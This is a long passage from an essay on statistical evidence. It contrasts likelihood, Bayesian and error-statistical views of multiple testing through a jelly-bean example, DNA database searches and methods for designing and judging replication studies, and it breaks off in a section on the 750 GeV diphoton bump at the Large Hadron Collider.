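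Selection weakens the evidence less when the 20 trials test 20 different colours. Even if the reader learns only that green came out highest, at 2.97, the ratio for "only green is harmful" over "no colour is harmful" is still 82, because the other colours again cancel out. But she cannot check whether several other colours came close, a pattern that might suggest a fault in how the researchers diagnosed acne.

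Lew himself condemns cherry picking because it gives "a false impression of the nature of the total evidence". He quotes the statistician John Tukey, who said that people would interpret a report of an unusual deal of cards differently if they knew it was one of a thousand deals. Lew and his critics disagree about complete reports. The critics think that even a reader who has all 20 results should give the green result less credit because nobody singled it out beforehand.

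### A deck of 52 aces of diamonds

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* discusses the best-known test of this disagreement, which comes from Royall. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards, turns over the top one and finds the ace of diamonds. The chance of this is one in 52 if the deck is normal, but it is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, above Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence. If the card had been the seven of clubs, the evidence would have favoured a deck of 52 sevens of clubs just as strongly.

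Mayo objects that this kind of evidence is guaranteed. Whatever card turns up, there is a trick deck that makes it 52 times as probable as a normal deck would, so a person who reasons this way will always find strong evidence against a normal deck, even when the deck is normal. Royall admitted that this "seems unfair", but he thought that people who find it disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. If they still think the deck is normal, they must have considered that trick deck so improbable to begin with that a ratio of 52 was not enough to change their minds.

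Some arithmetic supports him. Someone might give even odds that the deck is a trick deck, but have no idea which card it repeats. She then divides her probability among 52 possible trick decks, so the prior odds of 52 aces of diamonds against a normal deck are 1 to 52. Seeing the ace multiplies these odds by 52 and brings them back to even. The first card shows her which card a trick deck would have to repeat, but doesn't make a trick deck any more likely.

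A second draw does give her a reason. She puts the card back, shuffles and draws again. If she gets the ace of diamonds again, her odds rise to 52 to 1, and any other card rules out a deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The first card from a normal deck will always match some trick deck, but the second card will match the first only once in 52 times.

Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’*, gives a similar answer to an example that helped turn Birnbaum against the likelihood principle. An investigator takes one reading of an unknown quantity with an instrument that is either perfect or subject to errors of up to almost 100 units. Any reading favours the hypothesis that the instrument is perfect and the true value equals the reading over every hypothesis with a faulty instrument, by at least 100 to 1. Lew replies that this ratio compares hypotheses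 about the instrument and the quantity together, while Birnbaum's complaint is about the instrument alone.

He makes the point with two urns. One urn contains balls of a single unknown colour. The other contains balls of 201 colours, with no colour making up more than 1% of the balls. Drawing one ball from an unidentified urn gives no evidence about which urn it came from, because every ball has some colour. A second ball of the same colour favours the single-colour urn by at least 100 to 1, and a second ball of a different colour rules that urn out.

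Lew reaches this result by counting only how many different colours have appeared. He says averaging over the possible values of the irrelevant quantity would give the same answer. Either step is sensible for balls and cards, where no colour or card is special. But averaging requires a prior, which Royall's followers hoped to avoid, and in less symmetrical problems the answer could depend on the choice of prior.

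After ten tosses of a coin, someone can propose a more extreme hypothesis of this kind, that each toss was certain to land as it did. The data are 1,024 times more probable under this hypothesis than under the hypothesis of a fair coin. The statistician George Barnard complained in 1972 that there is always such a rival, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Lew answers that the law of likelihood compares values of a parameter within one statistical model. The usual model of coin tossing has a single chance of heads for all the tosses, so it does not include a hypothesis that sets a separate chance for each. When he made the same argument in the comments on the Error Statistics post, another reader asked what would stop someone from expanding the model to include both hypotheses. Lew's restriction excludes silly hypotheses, but an analyst still has to choose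 the model and may do so after seeing the data.

### Severity

Mayo wants a measure of evidence that counts against such hypotheses without relying on anyone's prior. In her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the test had a high probability of giving a less favourable result if the claim were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test that the claim has passed.

For example, a researcher observes a mean of 2 with a standard error of 1. To find the severity for the claim that the true mean is above 1, she supposes that it is exactly 1 and works out how often the observed mean would then fall below 2. The answer is 84.1%. In general,

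severity for "above m" = Φ((observed mean − m) / standard error)

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.977 |
| Above 1 | 0.841 |
| Above 2 | 0.5 |
| Above 3 | 0.159 |

The first figure is 1 minus the one-sided p-value of 0.023. The others show how large an effect the researcher can reasonably claim. She has good evidence that the true mean is above 0 and poor evidence that it is above 2, although 2 is the best-supported single value.

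Unlike power, severity depends on the actual result. In the earlier example, 100 measurements had a mean of 0.196 and the investigator rejected 0 in favour of 0.5. The severity is 0.975 for "above 0" but only about 0.001 for "above 0.5", so Mayo would not accept the investigator's conclusion either.

Mayo and Cox use the same reasoning for results that are not significant. If the observed mean had been 0.5, the severity would be 0.994 for the claim that the true mean is below 3, since a true mean of 3 would nearly always have produced a larger result. For the claim that it is below 1, the severity would be only 0.69. This explains why a nonsignificant result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect.

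Severity also applies to composite hypotheses, which Royall's method cannot handle. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* takes up his example of a new treatment that succeeds in 9 of 17 patients, compared with about 20% for the old one. Royall would not call this strong evidence that the new success rate is above 20%, because that claim includes a rate of 90%, and the data favour 20% over 90% by 22 to 1. Mayo replies that someone who claims a rate above 20% is not claiming 90%. The severity is 0.997 for "above 20%", 0.96 for "above 30%", 0.5 for "above 50%" and practically zero for "above 90%". These figures seem a more useful summary of the trial than declining to assess the claim.

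Now suppose the researcher tested 20 independent effects and reported only the largest observed mean, which was 2. If all 20 true effects are zero, the chance that the largest observed mean falls below 2 is 0.977²⁰, or about 0.63, so the search has reduced the severity for "above 0" from 0.977 to 0.63. Mayo and Cox conclude that such a test does not provide good evidence of a real effect, even if there are other reasons to believe in one.

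The trick deck is an extreme case. After one card, the severity for "52 aces of diamonds" is zero, because any card from a normal deck was certain to fit some trick deck equally well. After a second ace of diamonds, the severity is 51/52, or about 0.98. By then Mayo and Royall would both say the evidence for the trick deck is strong, and they disagree only about the first card.

### Whether error rates matter in a single case

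Royall thought error rates help answer the question of how to act, because they describe what happens over many uses of a procedure. Mayo and Cox argue that what really matters is "what those error rates reveal" about the source of the data. In their example, a person whose weight shows no change on several well-calibrated scales can conclude that she has gained little or no weight. Her conclusion is justified because these scales would have shown a gain if there had been one, not because people who reason this way are seldom wrong in the long run.

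On this view, searching through 20 effects is a problem because the search was bad at distinguishing a real effect from chance on this occasion, not because a researcher who does it throughout her career will make many mistakes. Mayo and Cox do not ask for a correction every time researchers run several tests. When an experiment varies several factors at once, researchers use the p-value for each factor to answer a separate question. The difficulty arises when they keep only the question with the smallest p-value.

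A follower of Royall can agree that the search was a poor design and still deny that this affects the likelihood ratio it produced. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, discusses a common form of this reply, that error-rate methods must be wrong because they lead to different interpretations of the same evidence. She answers that the critics call the evidence "the same" only because they have already decided that error rates are irrelevant to it. This is fair, but her opponents can similarly reply that anyone who objects to a likelihood ratio because it leaves out the search has already assumed that the search matters to the evidence.

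Bayesians can account for the search through the prior. A hypothesis researchers predicted usually had something in its favour beforehand, while one they found by searching often did not. Mayo objects that one team might predict a hypothesis and another might find the same one by searching. The hypothesis might be equally plausible in both cases, but she wants to give the first team's result more credit. The Bayesian philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz accepts that it should make no difference whether a theory came before or after the observations, though he admits that many statisticians find this "strong medicine".

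Mayo's more practical objection is that people easily convince themselves that a pattern they just found was plausible all along. The physician Ben Goldacre found that medical journals defended trials that had switched outcomes after the data came in, because the editors trusted their own judgment about which switches were reasonable. If the only safeguard is a low prior, it depends on the judgment of the people most likely to be biased.

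In a variation on the jelly-bean study, one researcher first draws a colour from a hat and seals its name in an envelope. The team then tests all 20 colours and publishes every result. Green comes out highest, at two standard errors above zero. If the colour in the envelope is green, the hypothesis about green was chosen in advance, and the severity for the claim that green is harmful is 0.977. If it is mauve, the hypothesis about green came from a search, and the severity is 0.63. But the draw had nothing to do with which dyes cause acne, so it is hard to see how opening the envelope could change the evidence about green.

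Mayo compares a researcher who finds a hypothesis by searching to a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. She could rightly say that the envelope fixed a target the researchers might have missed, and that researchers who announced only the colour in the envelope would raise far fewer false alarms. But a prediction normally impresses people because of the knowledge behind it, and drawing a colour from a hat takes no knowledge. The example seems to favour Lew and the Bayesians on the narrow question of what a complete set of results shows. It helps less when readers cannot see the complete set or have to trust the researchers' own opinion of what was plausible, which are the cases that worry Mayo most.

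### Hypotheses suggested by the data

Lew's position is closer to Mayo's than his argument about green suggests. He warns that researchers cannot test a hypothesis with the data that suggested it, because those data are bound to support it. This may seem to contradict his claim that the evidence about green is unchanged. He could reconcile the two by saying that the likelihood ratio is correct but the hypothesis started with a low prior, as with the first card from the deck.

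Researchers can sometimes let the data guide an analysis without having to correct the p-value. Mayo and Cox describe a researcher who plans to study how one quantity depends on another, looks at the data and decides to use the logarithms of both. If she does so because the relationship between the logarithms is closer to a straight line, they see no need for a correction and think the change makes her p-value more trustworthy. She does need a correction if she tries several versions and keeps the one with the smallest p-value. They are less hopeful about correcting for the discovery of an unexpected effect, because the correction has to be based on a list of the other patterns that would have caught the researchers' attention, and usually nobody can write that list.

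Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, show that the same difficulty can arise when a researcher runs only one test. They distinguish four procedures:

| Procedure | Tests performed | Might different data have led to a different test? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the only test available | One | No |
| Choose one of many possible tests before seeing the data | One | No |
| Choose one test after seeing the data | One | Yes |
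| Perform many tests and report the best | Many | Yes |

Researchers accused of "fishing" take this to mean that they ran many tests. They reply, often truthfully, that they ran one test of a hypothesis they already held. Gelman and Loken believe that many of these researchers chose the test after seeing the data, and that this is enough to make the p-value wrong.

Suppose a researcher studying a treatment notices that men responded more strongly than women, so she tests the effect in men alone. If women had responded more strongly, she would have tested women instead. She calculates only one p-value, but if the treatment does nothing for either sex, her chance of p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%.

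Real studies may involve many such choices. Gelman and Loken discuss a paper by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women were three times as likely to wear red or pink when they were most fertile. A result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but a single scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

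Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it may seem unfair to criticize researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw, but they reply that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning. Pratt's engineer was criticized on the same grounds, over a voltmeter he never needed. But the broken voltmeter hardly changed the answer, while dozens of possible analyses can make a p-value almost meaningless.

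Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for researchers who say that a different result would have led to a different paper, and that they "found what we found". But a researcher who takes this position has to give up the p-value and consider how plausible the finding is. In a study of extrasensory perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, with p = 0.01. If every success rate were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 50% would now be over 99%. Gelman and Loken consider that prior absurd, given the poor record of earlier research. With a normal prior centred on 50% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the probability would be about 83% and the best estimate of the true rate would be 50.4%.

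A likelihoodist can ignore tests that the researchers might have run, but must account for choices that affect which data they keep. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and tails ten times, and the researcher finds reasons to discard six of the tails. The remaining ten heads and four tails favour a 70% chance of heads over a fair coin by 3.7 to 1, whereas all 20 tosses favour the fair coin by 5.7 to 1. Beall and Tracy excluded 31% of their participants for giving imprecise or uncertain answers. There is no sign that they did this to improve their result, but a likelihood ratio calculated from the remaining women is correct only if the exclusions were unrelated to who was wearing red.

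### Searching a DNA database

Searching a DNA database for a culprit is like the search for a harmful colour, because the police make many comparisons and act on the one that stands out. Pawitan (2021) uses DNA evidence in court to show that the frequentist, Bayesian and likelihood schools can differ substantially in how they quantify evidence, and the difference can be enormous in a database search.

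Suppose the police find DNA at a crime scene with a profile that one person in a million shares. They compare it with 100,000 profiles in a database and find one match. The matching man was certain to match if he left the DNA and had a one-in-a-million chance of matching if he did not, so the likelihood ratio is a million, however many other people the police checked. Someone who corrects for the number of profiles searched will replace "one in a million" with about "one in ten", which is the chance of at least one false match if the person who left the DNA is not in the database (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰).

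The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that a court might want to know the probability that the defendant is the source of the DNA, given the match. That also depends on who else could have left it. Suppose a million other people are possible sources, each as plausible beforehand as the defendant, and ignore laboratory errors and close relatives. If the police had tested only him, they should expect about one of the million others to match too, so the probability that he is the source would be 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The database search has excluded 99,999 of the others, so the police should expect about 0.9 matches among the remaining 900,001, and the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

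The table shows what happens in larger searches, if there is still only one match.

| Profiles searched | Chance of a false match if the source is not among them | Probability that the matching person is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 53% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 67% |
| 900,000 | 59% | 91% |

As a DNA search includes more people, the error rate rises, but the case against the only person who matches gets stronger. If the search included everyone who could have left the DNA, that person would have to be the source.

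The corrected figure is valid for a different question, which is whether the source is anywhere in the database. A single match is about ten times as probable if the source is among the 100,000 people in the database as it is if the source is elsewhere. The prior odds that the source is in the database are about 1 to 9, so the odds after the search are 10 to 9, which again gives 53%. Errors arise from combining a figure with the wrong prior. A juror who applies the ratio of ten to one particular man's prior odds of one in a million will think him almost certainly innocent, while a juror who applies the ratio of a million to even odds will think him almost certainly guilty.

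Mayo and Cox also reject a correction for the database search, although they require one for the search through 20 effects. There may be no effect to find, whereas somebody certainly left the DNA sample, so excluding one person makes everyone else slightly more likely to be the source. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but the source may not be in the database. If he isn't, every match is false, just as every significant result is false when all 20 colours are harmless. Mayo and Cox say that the low rate of false matches makes a match good evidence against the person who matches. The match is good evidence in this example, but there is still a 47% chance that he is not the source.

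## Why a fresh replication removes the conflict

Lew and Mayo disagree about whether testing 19 other colours weakens the evidence against green jelly beans, but both could accept the result of a fresh replication on green alone. In a fresh replication, researchers collect a new data set to test a hypothesis they fixed before seeing any of it. Lew thinks this is the only way for the jelly bean researchers to report a conclusion about green without hedging it.

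### Testing green again

Suppose the researchers recruit new volunteers. Before collecting any data, they write down the hypothesis that green jelly beans cause acne, how they will measure acne, how many volunteers they will study and which test they will use. They will run the test once and publish the result whatever it is.

In the first study, the p-value of 0.003 concerned only green, while the family-wise error rate concerned all 20 colours. The replication has only one null hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio, the p-value and alpha all concern the same question. A Bonferroni correction for one test leaves the threshold at 0.05. Rubin and his critics would count the same repetitions, because there is no search to include or leave out, and Mayo would calculate the severity without adjustment. Fixing the number of volunteers also avoids a dispute about stopping rules.

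The search now has little effect on the error rate. Suppose the researchers always retest the colour with the smallest p-value if it is below 0.05, and claim an effect only if the new p-value is also below 0.05. If all 20 colours are harmless, 64% of first studies will lead to a replication, and 5% of those replications will be significant. The researchers will make a false claim in

0.64 × 0.05 = 3.2%

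of their projects. The 64% is now the chance that they waste money on a replication. Even if they had started with 1,000 colours and nearly always found one to retest, they would make a false claim at most 5% of the time.

A fresh replication protects against false claims only if the team keeps to its plan. If there is no real effect, a team that is willing to run up to three replications and publish the first one significant at the 5% level has a 14% chance of making a false claim. A team that waits to see the new data before deciding whether to analyse men, women or both also raises its error rate, because its choice of analysis depends on the data. Gelman and Loken call this problem the "garden of forking paths".

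Suppose the new study is large enough that the suspected effect would give z = 3 on average. The test then has 85% power, and the likelihood ratio for that effect over no effect is exp(3z − 4.5). After the first study, the researcher who had divided his prior among the 20 colours gave odds of 2 to 1 that green causes acne. His colleague, who had given green even odds before that study, gave 40 to 1.

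| Replication result | p-value | Likelihood ratio | His odds, from 2 to 1 | Her odds, from 40 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2.8 | 0.005 | 49 for the effect | 100 to 1 for | 2,000 to 1 for |
| z = 0.5 | 0.62 | 20 for no effect | 10 to 1 against | 2 to 1 for |

If z is 0.5, they still disagree, because the replication doesn't show how plausible green was before anyone tested it. But they agree on how strong the new evidence is, and if another replication gave the same result, her odds would be 10 to 1 against too. Neither should rule out a weaker effect, because z = 0.5 is exactly as likely under an effect a third as large, with an expected z of 1, as it is under no effect.

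The researchers can also calculate beforehand how informative the replication is likely to be. If green is harmless, they have a 79% chance of a likelihood ratio of at least 8 favoring no effect and a 1.4% chance of a ratio of at least 8 favoring the effect. If the effect is real and as large as they suppose, the same percentages apply in reverse. In the remaining cases, about 20%, the evidence will be weak.

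Replicating also takes fewer volunteers than making the first study large enough to keep its power after a correction. A harmless colour has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance of being significant in two tests at the 5% level, which matches the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests. Suppose each test in the first study has 80% power without a correction. To keep that power with Bonferroni, the researchers would need 1.9 times as many volunteers for every colour. If they instead left the first study unchanged and retested each significant colour with twice as many volunteers, they would detect a harmful colour 78% of the time. With only one harmful colour, this would take about 38% fewer volunteers on average than the Bonferroni design.

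### The significance filter

A replication also gives a better estimate of how large the effect is. Lew shows why by simulating 100 experiments, each with five observations from a population with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The median observed mean was 0.97 and the median standard deviation was 0.94, both close to what theory predicts. He then kept only the experiments in which a test against a mean of zero gave p < 0.05. In these, the median mean was 1.2 and the median standard deviation was 0.78. The t test divides the mean by a standard error calculated from the observed standard deviation, so samples that happen to have a high mean or little spread are more likely to be significant. Among the significant results, the median of the usual standardised effect size (the mean divided by the standard deviation) was about 50% too large.

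This exaggeration is called the significance filter, or the winner's curse. It comes from paying attention only to significant results, and it can happen even when nobody does anything wrong. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called it a type M error, for magnitude. It is neither a type I nor a type II error, because the null hypothesis in Lew's simulation was false and the researcher correctly rejected it.

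*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) describes the problem as especially severe when power is low. The table gives the average exaggeration among significant results for a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error.

| Power of the study | Average exaggeration if significant |
|---|---|
| 20% | 125% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% |

An underpowered study can reach significance only if chance adds a lot to the true effect, so its significant estimates are exaggerated. When power is below 50%, 95% confidence intervals from significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time, and at 20% power only about 87% of the time. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse because it lowers the power. If a study has 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, moving the threshold to 0.005 raises the average exaggeration from 12%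 to 29%.

A reader can't correct a single result for the effect of the selection filter with any certainty. An observed mean of 1.5 may exaggerate a true mean of 1 or understate a true mean of 2. If the researchers would have reported the replication whatever it found, its estimate has not passed through the filter and is no more likely to be too high than too low.

### How large the replication should be

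The filter can lead researchers to make a replication too small. The sample size needed for a given power is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the effect size. If the original estimate is 50% too large, the replication needs 1.5², or 2.25, times as many observations as a researcher would calculate from that estimate. A researcher who uses the estimate to plan for 80% power will have 46%.

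In the green jelly-bean study, z was 2.97. A replication of the same size has an expected z of about 3 only if the original estimate was right. If the estimate was 50% too large, the expected z is about 2 and the power is 51%. Lew advises researchers to give a replication more power than the original study, but many unknowingly give it less. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) describes researchers who read a literature full of large effects and then use those effects to plan their next study.

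Even an estimate that has not passed through the filter is uncertain. Pawel, Consonni and Held (2022), in *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies*, point out that treating it as the true effect amounts to assuming that the original study had no standard error, or to choosing a prior to match the data. They recommend using the original data and anything else the replicators know to form a range of plausible effects, then choosing a sample size that gives a high enough average chance of success over that range.

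For green jelly beans, this makes a large difference. Suppose the researchers want a 90% chance that the replication is significant in the same direction:

| How they treat the original estimate | Replication size, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| As exactly right | 1.2 times |
| As uncertain, but equally likely to be too high or too low | 2.0 times |
| As uncertain and probably exaggerated, so they reduce it by a quarter | 4.2 times |

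The last row uses a normal prior centred on zero, with a variance three times the square of the original standard error. Pawel and colleagues would also allow for real differences between the two studies, such as a different population of volunteers, and this allowance would increase the size further.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often a replication of the same size should succeed, meaning that it is significant at the 5% level in the same direction. If the original estimate were exactly right, a replication of a finding with p = 0.05 would have a 50% chance of success. Using the estimated distribution of true effects in each field, they put the chance at 25% for experimental economics, 22% for psychology and 10% for experimental social science. Publication bias does not explain these low figures if journals select only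 on the p-value, because it then changes how many findings with p = 0.05 are published but not the mixture of large and small true effects behind them.

With so little power, a failed replication is weak evidence. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near-null" if a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of success. In experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near-null. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because most replications of that size would fail even if the effect were larger. By contrast, in the jelly-bean replication with 85% power, a non-significant result alone would favour no effect by about 6.5 to 1.

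Vu and Faridani therefore advise replicators to use the largest sample they can. This is good advice, but a very large replication can bring back the conflict between a fixed threshold and the likelihood ratio. If the expected z under the suspected effect is above 3.92, a result that just reaches z = 1.96 favours no effect over the suspected effect. A fresh replication removes the conflict that comes from searching, but replicators with a very large sample still have to lower alpha or look at the likelihood ratio.

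### Whether to pool the two studies

After the replication, the researchers have two sets of data on green jelly beans, and ignoring one seems wasteful. Suppose that the studies were the same size and the replication gave z = 0.5. Pooling all the data gives

z = (2.97 + 0.5)/√2 = 2.45

and p = 0.014. The pooled result is significant, although the new data favoured no effect by 20 to 1. If all 20 colours are harmless and the researchers follow the same rule for choosing a colour to retest, they will get a pooled p-value below 0.05 in about 24% of their projects, compared with 3.2% if they judge the replication alone.

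Pooling can go wrong even if there was only one colour to begin with. In *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) imagine a field in which researchers always follow up a significant positive result and never follow up a significant negative one. They follow up a non-significant result 10% of the time if it comes from the first study and 2% of the time if it comes from a later one. Each new study is unbiased, because the decision to run it came before its data existed. But the first studies that get a successor have unusually promising results, with an average z of 0.49 even when the null hypothesis is true. An ordinary test that pools two studies will then reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time, and one that pools five will do so 53% of the time. Ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme follow-up rates to make the problem easy to see, but some inflation is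 likely whenever researchers are keener to follow up encouraging results. Correcting the p-value would require knowing how likely a new study was after every possible result, which nobody knows.

Likelihood ratios avoid this difficulty. The chance that someone runs a second study depends on the first study's data and not directly on which hypothesis is true, so it cancels from the ratio, as a stopping rule does. For green, multiplying the first study's ratio of 40 by the replication's ratio of 1/20 gives 2 in favour of the effect. The researcher who gave green prior odds of 1 to 20 again ends at 10 to 1 against. He can safely use all the data because his prior already allows for the 20 colours. Someone who reported only the combined ratio of 2 would leave readers to make that allowance themselves.

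Researchers can multiply e-values in the same way, as in the extended trial that Chugg and colleagues describe. But the guarantee against false alarms applies to one null hypothesis, and the researchers chose green from 20. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, they would need a product of 20 × 20, or 400. The first study contributed an e-value of 40, so the replication has to contribute 10, which requires a z of at least 2.27. If they ignored the first study, the replication would need an e-value of 20 on its own, or a z of at least 2.50, so the original data still help even after correcting for the search. An ordinary test of the replication alone needs only z = 1.96, but it does not allow them to keep adding studies until they have enough evidence.

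### Requiring both studies to be convincing

Drug regulators often want each study to be convincing by itself. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) describes the two-trials rule as the standard requirement of the US Food and Drug Administration. Under this rule, a drug needs two independent trials, each with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. If the drug does nothing, the chance that both trials meet this threshold is 0.025², or one in 1,600.

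Held distinguishes this overall error rate from what he calls the partial error rate, the chance of declaring success when the effect is real in only one of the trials. An effect might be real in only one trial because of something peculiar to that trial's patients or design. The two-trials rule keeps the partial error rate to at most 2.5%, but pooling sets no useful limit on it. For example, Fisher's method multiplies the trials' p-values. At the same overall error rate as the two-trials rule, a p-value below 0.00006 in one trial is enough for success whatever the other trial shows. Held finds this unacceptable in a method for judging replicability.

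Under the two-trials rule, a drug with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.026 fails, while one with 0.024 in both trials passes. Even if each trial has 80% power, both will succeed only 64% of the time. Held recommends Eugene Edgington's method, under which a drug passes if its two p-values add up to at most 0.035. This method has the same overall error rate as the two-trials rule and a partial error rate of at most 3.5%. In Held's simulations, it raised the chance of detecting a real effect by three to five percentage points.

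The two-trials rule does not directly estimate the effect, and deriving an estimate from it can give strange results. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives an example in which two trials have identical estimates but the combined estimate is larger.

The figure of one in 1,600 holds only if the regulator knew which drug to test before the first trial. If researchers pick the best of 20 harmless colours and then retest it, both results meet the rule about 1% of the time. Since they retest only colours that passed the first test, the rule amounts to judging the replication alone with a one-sided test.

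### Measuring how well the replication agrees

A replication can be significant and still disagree with the original study, for example if it has a very large sample and finds a tenth of the original effect. Several methods therefore compare the two results.

The psychologists Josine Verhagen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers proposed the replication Bayes factor in 2014. As *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) explains, it compares a sceptic, who believes there is no effect, with an advocate, who believes the original study. The advocate's prior is a normal curve centred on the original estimate, with the original standard error as its standard deviation. The Bayes factor measures how much better one of them predicted the new data than the other. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) extends the method to experiments that compare several groups.

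For green jelly beans, the replication Bayes factor is 35 in favour of the advocate if the replication gives z = 2.8, and 5.7 in favour of the sceptic if it gives z = 0.5. Both are weaker than the corresponding likelihood ratios of 49 and 20 because the advocate's predictions are vaguer. The method uses the original data only to state the advocate's hypothesis, so the search through 20 colours can't inflate the evidence. However, the significance filter can make the advocate too optimistic, and the Bayes factor may then favour the sceptic when the true effect is real but small.

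Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, argues that the two studies should not have equal standing, because the purpose of a replication is to challenge the original. He imagines a sceptic who doubts large effects and has a prior centred on zero. He calculates how narrow this prior would have to be to make the original result unconvincing, then checks whether the replication's result conflicts with that prior. If it does, the sceptic's position is no longer tenable and the replication succeeds. Held's sceptical p-value is the smallest significance level at which the replication succeeds.

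When the two studies are the same size, the calculation is simple. The sceptical p-value is the ordinary two-sided p-value for z_S, where

1/z_S² = 1/z_original² + 1/z_replication²

In Held's example, the original study found an effect of 0.57 with p = 0.0005, and a replication of the same size found 0.33 with p = 0.046. Both are significant at the 5% level, but the sceptical p-value is 0.083. The sceptical p-value is always larger than both ordinary p-values, and it depends on the relative size of the effects. If both studies have p = 0.01 and the same estimated effect, the sceptical p-value is 0.069. If the replication instead reached p = 0.01 with four times the sample, its estimated effect is half as large and the sceptical p-value rises to 0.14. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2024) concludes more generally that, for the same p-values, a larger replication counts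 as less successful. The reason is the same as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

The original version is so strict that, when both null hypotheses are true, its error rate is well below that of the two-trials rule. *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022) recalibrates it to match that rule's overall error rate. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) gives a version based on Bayes factors. It finds a sceptical prior that would make the original result unconvincing, then compares how well that prior and the advocate's prior predicted the replication result.

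The table applies the main methods to green jelly beans, with an original z of 2.97 and a replication of the same size.

| Method | Replication gives z = 2.8 | Replication gives z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of the replication alone | 0.005 | 0.62 |
| p-value of the pooled data | 0.00005 | 0.014 |
| Two-trials rule | Success | Failure |
| Likelihood ratio from both studies | 2,000 for the effect | 2 for the effect |
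| Replication Bayes factor | 35 for the effect | 5.7 for no effect |
| Sceptical p-value | 0.04 | 0.62 |

All the methods lead to the same conclusion when the replication gives z = 2.8. When it gives z = 0.5, the pooled p-value and the combined likelihood ratio still favour an effect, because both use the original result without adjusting for the search. The likelihood ratio favours it only slightly, and the prior odds of 1 to 20 are enough to reverse this, but the pooled p-value has no comparable correction. For a result found by searching, it therefore seems best to report the replication alone first. Researchers can then give the combined likelihood ratio and the number of colours they tested, for readers who want to use all the evidence.

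### Splitting one data set in two

Researchers who cannot run a new study sometimes divide the data they have. They search one half for patterns, choose a hypothesis, and test it on the other half. If they assigned observations to the halves at random and did not look at the second half beforehand, the test has its stated error rate, no matter how much they explored the first half.

Splitting the data greatly reduces power. A test that would have 80% power with all the data has only 51% with half. In the jelly-bean study, a real effect would also have to stand out in the first half before anyone tested it in the second. If the researchers required p < 0.05 in both halves, they would detect it only 26% of the time. A Bonferroni correction with all the data has the same 0.25% chance of a false claim about each harmless colour, but would detect the effect 41% of the time. When researchers can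 list the tests they might run, correcting for them is therefore better than splitting the data. Splitting is more useful when they can't, as in the studies that worried Gelman and Loken, or when there is plenty of data. If an effect has an expected z of 5 in the full data set, a test on half the data would still have 94% power.

A statistician commenting on Gelman's blog post *In one of life's horrible ironies* recalled that a colleague had thought of such a split for epidemiological research with enough participants to support it. The head of the project hated the idea, and the team never tried it. Another reader objected that a chance correlation in the full sample would probably appear in both halves, so the second half could not confirm anything. This is mistaken if the observations are independent, because when there is no real correlation, the second half has a 5% chance of showing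 a significant one, whatever the first half showed.

But the objection holds for flaws that affect the whole data set. If the volunteers who ate green jelly beans were younger than the others, both halves would show a link between green jelly beans and acne, and splitting the data more carefully would not help. Researchers who dislike the result of one random split can also try another without reporting the first, which would be harder if they had to recruit new volunteers.

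Geneticists have used a design partway between splitting and replicating. They measure hundreds of thousands of genetic markers in some of their participants, and then only the most promising markers in the rest. The second stage costs much less per person because it covers so few markers, and the standard analysis treats it as a replication. But all the participants come from one study, so a flaw in recruitment could affect both stages.

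## What replications have settled and where they fall short

Particle physicists can often get fresh data by running the same accelerator for longer. At the Large Hadron Collider, two famous bumps in the data looked about equally convincing at first, but one was confirmed and the other disappeared as more data came in.

### Two bumps at the Large Hadron Collider

In December 2015, the Large Hadron Collider's ATLAS and CMS experiments both reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV. An unknown particle that decays into two photons would produce such a bump. The ATLAS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s = 13 TeV*, put the local significance at 3.9 standard errors. But the physicists had searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and allowed for bumps of many widths, so the global significance was only 2.1. As one-sided p-values,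 these are about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 56.

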